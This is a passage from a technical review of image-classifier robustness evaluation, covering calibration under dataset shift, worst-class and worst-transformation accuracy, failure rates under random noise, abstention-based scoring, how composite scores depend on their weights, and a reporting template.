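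Artificial corruptions may not be a good guide to real shifts, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a different mammography scanner. For single networks, calibration on the shifted images improved most when the temperature was chosen using the ordinary validation images plus about a tenth as many unrelated photographs of textures. But this often made calibration worse on the original kind of image, and for groups of networks whose answers are averaged, it tended to make calibration worse on shifted images too. A report should therefore give the calibration error on both the original and the harder test set.

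A low ECE alone doesn't show that a classifier is good. One that always answered "horse" with a confidence of 10% would be perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, particularly for small test sets. Roschewitz and colleagues add the Brier score, which needs no bins and penalises wrong answers as well as poorly calibrated confidence. For each image, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest). For the cat picture, the total is 1.51 before temperature scaling and 1.03 after it.

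Calibration also needs its own test because other kinds of robustness don't predict it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet models and found no significant correlation between calibration error and robustness to either corruptions or adversarial attacks.

### The worst class and the worst transformation

Average accuracy can hide a class on which the classifier fails most of the time. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) describes an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an average accuracy of 84.5% on clean images and 43.6% under attack. For cats, the figures are 67.2% and 17.6%. *WAT* (2023) reports a similar gap for TRADES, whose robust accuracy is 46% on average and 23% on the worst class. According to *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), the gap between the best and worst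 classes reaches 40 to 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, and six points even on MNIST.

When a classifier is less robust on some classes than others, an adversary can exploit the difference by attacking only the weakest class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose weakest class is "human".

Researchers disagree about how much adversarial training contributes to differences in accuracy between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* calls these differences negligible after ordinary training. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) finds that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already have uneven robust accuracy across classes when the attack is small enough that they still classify some images correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* also finds gaps in ordinary networks, but says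 that adversarial training tends to widen them. A tester can settle the question for her own network by comparing its class scores with those of an ordinarily trained one.

Measuring worst-class accuracy reliably requires enough test images per class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 per class, so the 17.6% accuracy on cats has a margin of error of 2.4 points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, so although *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* found a class with zero robust accuracy, that class's true accuracy could be 3%.

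With even fewer images per class, the lowest class accuracy is mostly due to chance. ImageNetV2 has ten images in each of 1,000 classes. If a classifier's true accuracy were 70% on every class, there would still be about an 80% chance that at least one class scored 20% or less. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* also reports the average accuracy over the worst fifth of the classes, which is steadier but still comes out too low when there are few images per class.

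Average accuracy over several transformations can also be much higher than accuracy on one of them. The plain network on MNIST-C averages 90.7% over the 15 corruptions but scores 56.3% on shifted digits. Someone whose scanner sometimes misplaces the page needs the second figure. A report should give the accuracy for each transformation, or at least the average and the lowest.

### Failure rates under random perturbations

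If nobody is attacking a system, its user may care less about robust accuracy than about the failure rate under random perturbations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured both for 229 models. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, they estimate

$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

where each pixel value changes by a random amount up to a set radius. They average this probability over the images that the classifier gets right without any perturbation.

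The table shows three versions of an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.03 is close to the usual adversarial budget of 8/255. The columns for all images come from multiplying the published figures by clean accuracy, so they leave out the few misclassified images that a model might classify correctly once noise is added.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Radius 0.03, images first classified correctly | Radius 0.03, all images | Radius 0.12, images first classified correctly | Radius 0.12, all images |
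|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |

The ordinary network misclassifies every image under AutoAttack, but random noise of about the same size makes only 2.4% of its correct answers wrong. Someone who expects only light noise has no reason to give up 11 points of clean accuracy for adversarial training.

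Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally beats methods designed for random perturbations, even at resisting random ones. This conclusion depends on excluding the images that each network misclassifies before any perturbation. When all images are counted, the noise-trained network is about ten points ahead of the adversarially trained one at a radius of 0.03, is still ahead at 0.08 (86% to 82%), and falls behind only under heavier noise.

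The ranking of methods can depend on whether a robustness score counts images that the network misclassified before any perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes training a network to resist most perturbations rather than all of them. It scores networks by the share of images for which at least 99% of random perturbations leave the answer correct, and its method beat all others on CIFAR-10 by six points. When Zhang and colleagues retested the method and left out images misclassified before perturbation, it scored 92.6%, while PGD adversarial training scored 98.0%. Over all images, the method scored about 83% and PGD about 82%. Leaving out the misclassified images measures how stable correct answers are, while including them measures how often a user gets a correct answer. Both scores are reasonable, but a report must say which it uses.

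The type of noise matters too. At a nominal radius of 0.1, the ordinary network keeps 61.7% of its correct answers under uniform noise and 44.2% under Gaussian noise. The number of random copies per image limits how small a failure rate a tester can detect. If none of 100 copies fails, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 copies without a failure.

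### Five networks with three different winners

Spratling trained the same design of network, an 18-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10 in five ways. Besides ordinary and adversarial training, he added noise to the training images, blended them with intricate pictures such as fractals (PixMix), or added blends of two training images with blended labels (RegMixup). These are the accuracies:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted (CIFAR-10-C) | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
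|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 88.7% | 82.3% | 4.1% | 38.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.9% | 75.7% | **48.8%** | **59.4%** |
| PixMix | 94.1% | **88.3%** | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| RegMixup | **94.7%** | 80.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RegMixup is best on clean images, PixMix on corrupted ones and adversarial training under attack. On clean images, RegMixup leads ordinary training by only 0.2 points, well within sampling error. The other two methods lead by six points or more.

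For some uses, the table is enough to choose a network. PixMix is the right choice for sorting photographs taken in bad weather, since it loses almost no clean accuracy. If attacks are expected, adversarial training is the better choice, though it makes about ten more errors per hundred clean images. The table doesn't show what the networks do with an image that belongs to none of their classes.

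### Letting the classifier decline

A deployed classifier will eventually receive images that it should reject, such as a house number sent to a CIFAR-10 network. The simplest rule is to reject any image for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsuitable images but also rejects more pictures of horses and trucks that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

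Spratling measures both effects with the detection accuracy rate, which he adapted from an error rate by Zhu and colleagues. It is the share of images on which the classifier does one of these things:

- answers correctly
- declines, when its answer would have been wrong
- declines, when the image belongs to none of its classes

He sets one threshold per network, so that the network answers 95% of the clean images it gets right, and uses that threshold for every test set. For example, the ordinary network gets about 9,446 of 10,000 clean images right and answers 8,974 of those. Its detection accuracy rate on clean images is 93.2%, so it must also decline about 346 of its 554 errors. Its accuracy is 94.5% on all the clean images and 97.7% on the ones it answers.

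He uses two kinds of image that a CIFAR-10 network should reject. The images of unknown classes come from CIFAR-100 and from photographs of textures and house numbers. The unrecognisable images are random noise, blobs, and test images with their pixels shuffled or their patterns scrambled. Some labels are debatable here as well, because CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and a network gets no credit for calling one a truck.

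| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown classes | Unrecognisable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| Noise | 89.2% | 84.9% | 29.6% | 51.9% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Adversarial | 85.5% | 80.3% | 68.6% | 49.8% | 13.3% | 59.5% |
| PixMix | 92.9% | 85.4% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 99.7% | 74.3% |
| RegMixup | 93.3% | 82.2% | 14.8% | 69.4% | 90.0% | 69.9% |

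The adversarially trained network gives a class label to 87% of the unrecognisable images, a serious fault that none of the accuracies measure. Larger networks from RobustBench have the same fault, and the one by Bartoldson and colleagues labels 79% of the images. Two networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks labelled fewer, 51% and 61%.

RegMixup classifies no image correctly under either attack, so its 14.8% in the adversarial column comes entirely from declining to answer. A user who wants a label for a slightly perturbed image of a horse still doesn't get one. AutoAttack also searches for wrong answers regardless of confidence, so an adversary who aimed for high confidence too could probably get more images past the threshold.

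### How much a single score depends on its recipe

Spratling argues that a common unit lets us average over the five types of image and rank the networks. Adversarial training comes last on that average, below ordinary training. The next table shows the score recalculated from his results in three other ways.

| Training | All five types, 95% threshold | Clean, corrupted and adversarial only | All five types, 99% threshold | Lowest of the five types, 95% threshold |
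|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0 | 59.2 | 48.1 | 3.6 |
| Noise | 62.4 | 67.9 | 50.9 | **29.6** |
| Adversarial | 59.5 | **78.1** | 48.1 | 13.3 |
| PixMix | **74.3** | 61.3 | **71.2** | 5.6 |
| RegMixup | 69.9 | 63.4 | 56.3 | 14.8 |

When the two types of image that a classifier should reject are left out, adversarial training moves from last place to first, with a ten-point lead. With a threshold that keeps 99% of the correct clean answers instead of 95%, it ties with ordinary training. The two thresholds give similar rankings for PixMix and RegMixup, at the top, but not for the other three methods, although Spratling describes the rankings as similar.

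If an adversary can choose which type of image to send, the lowest score matters more than the average, and noise training does best by that measure. Even this result depends on how the tests are grouped, because the adversarial column combines $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The noise-trained network resists $\ell_2$ attacks fairly well, but its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks is only 4.1%.

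The average over five types is the share of correct decisions on a hypothetical stream of images in which each type makes up a fifth. Two of the five types should be rejected, so they make up 40% of the stream. If their share were below about 21%, with the other three types still equally common, adversarial training would score highest. Users can weight the types by their own proportions instead. With 90% clean images, 8% corrupted, 2% from unknown classes and no attacks, PixMix scores 92.2%, ordinary training 91.8% and adversarial training 84.4%.

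Hesse and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem, because their nine qualities have different units. Averaging the raw scores would not work, since a typical calibration error is about 0.005 and a network may have 90 million weights. Averaging ranks would treat small and large gaps alike, and adding new models would change the old results. They instead express each quality $s_i$ as a number of standard deviations $\sigma_i$ from the mean $\mu_i$ of their 326 models, and let the user choose the weights $w_i$:

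$$\mathrm{QUBA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The score reverses the sign for calibration error and network size, where lower is better. By default, robustness to attacks, corruptions and new image styles together get the same weight as network size alone, so robustness to attacks counts for one-eighteenth of the score. The best model by this score, a transformer called EVA02-B/14, keeps only 21% of its clean accuracy under attack. It scores 1.08 and the runner-up scores 1.03. If the runner-up had been one standard deviation more robust to attacks, it would have gained 0.06 and ranked first.

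A single score is safe to use for conclusions that hold under any reasonable choice of weights. In Spratling's results, PixMix beats ordinary training in all four columns, so a developer can adopt it with some confidence. The claim that adversarial training is worse than ordinary training no longer holds once the weights or the threshold change. Anyone who publishes a single score should print the separate results beside it, state the weights, and show the score under at least one other set of weights.

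### A reporting template

Most of the information in the template below takes a line or two to state. Dong and colleagues' appendix is a good example for attacks. For their main multi-step attack, they report a step size of 0.15 times the budget, 20 steps with full access to the classifier and ten when transferring perturbations from another network, and a search for the smallest successful budget.

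A confidence interval for accuracy on corrupted images has to account for repeated use of the same photographs. The 750,000 images in CIFAR-10-C are 75 versions of each of 10,000 photographs. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error would be 0.1 points if all 750,000 images were independent, and 0.8 points if there were only 10,000 independent images. The actual margin is somewhere in between. A tester can estimate it by repeatedly drawing 10,000 of the original photographs at random, with replacement, and recalculating the accuracy each time with all 75 versions of each.

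| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Test sets | Name and version of each set, how its makers chose or changed the images, and any overlap with the training images |
| Sample sizes | Number of images, number of distinct originals, and images per class |
| Accuracy | Clean and harder accuracy side by side, each with a 95% interval, and the spread over several training runs |
| Changed answers | Paired table of images right and wrong before and after the change |
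| Weak points | Accuracy for each transformation, and for the worst class if it has enough images |
| Attack settings | Norm, budget, attacks, steps, step size, restarts, and a curve of accuracy against budget |
| Random perturbations | Type and size of noise, copies per image, and whether the score includes images that were wrong from the start |
| Confidence | Calibration error and Brier score on the original and harder sets, with the bins used |
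| Declining to answer | Threshold, how the tester chose it, and results on images from unknown classes |
| Label checks | Number of images that people relabelled, how the tester picked them, and the share of wrong labels in each set |
| Comparison | The same results for an ordinary network of the same design, trained on the same images |
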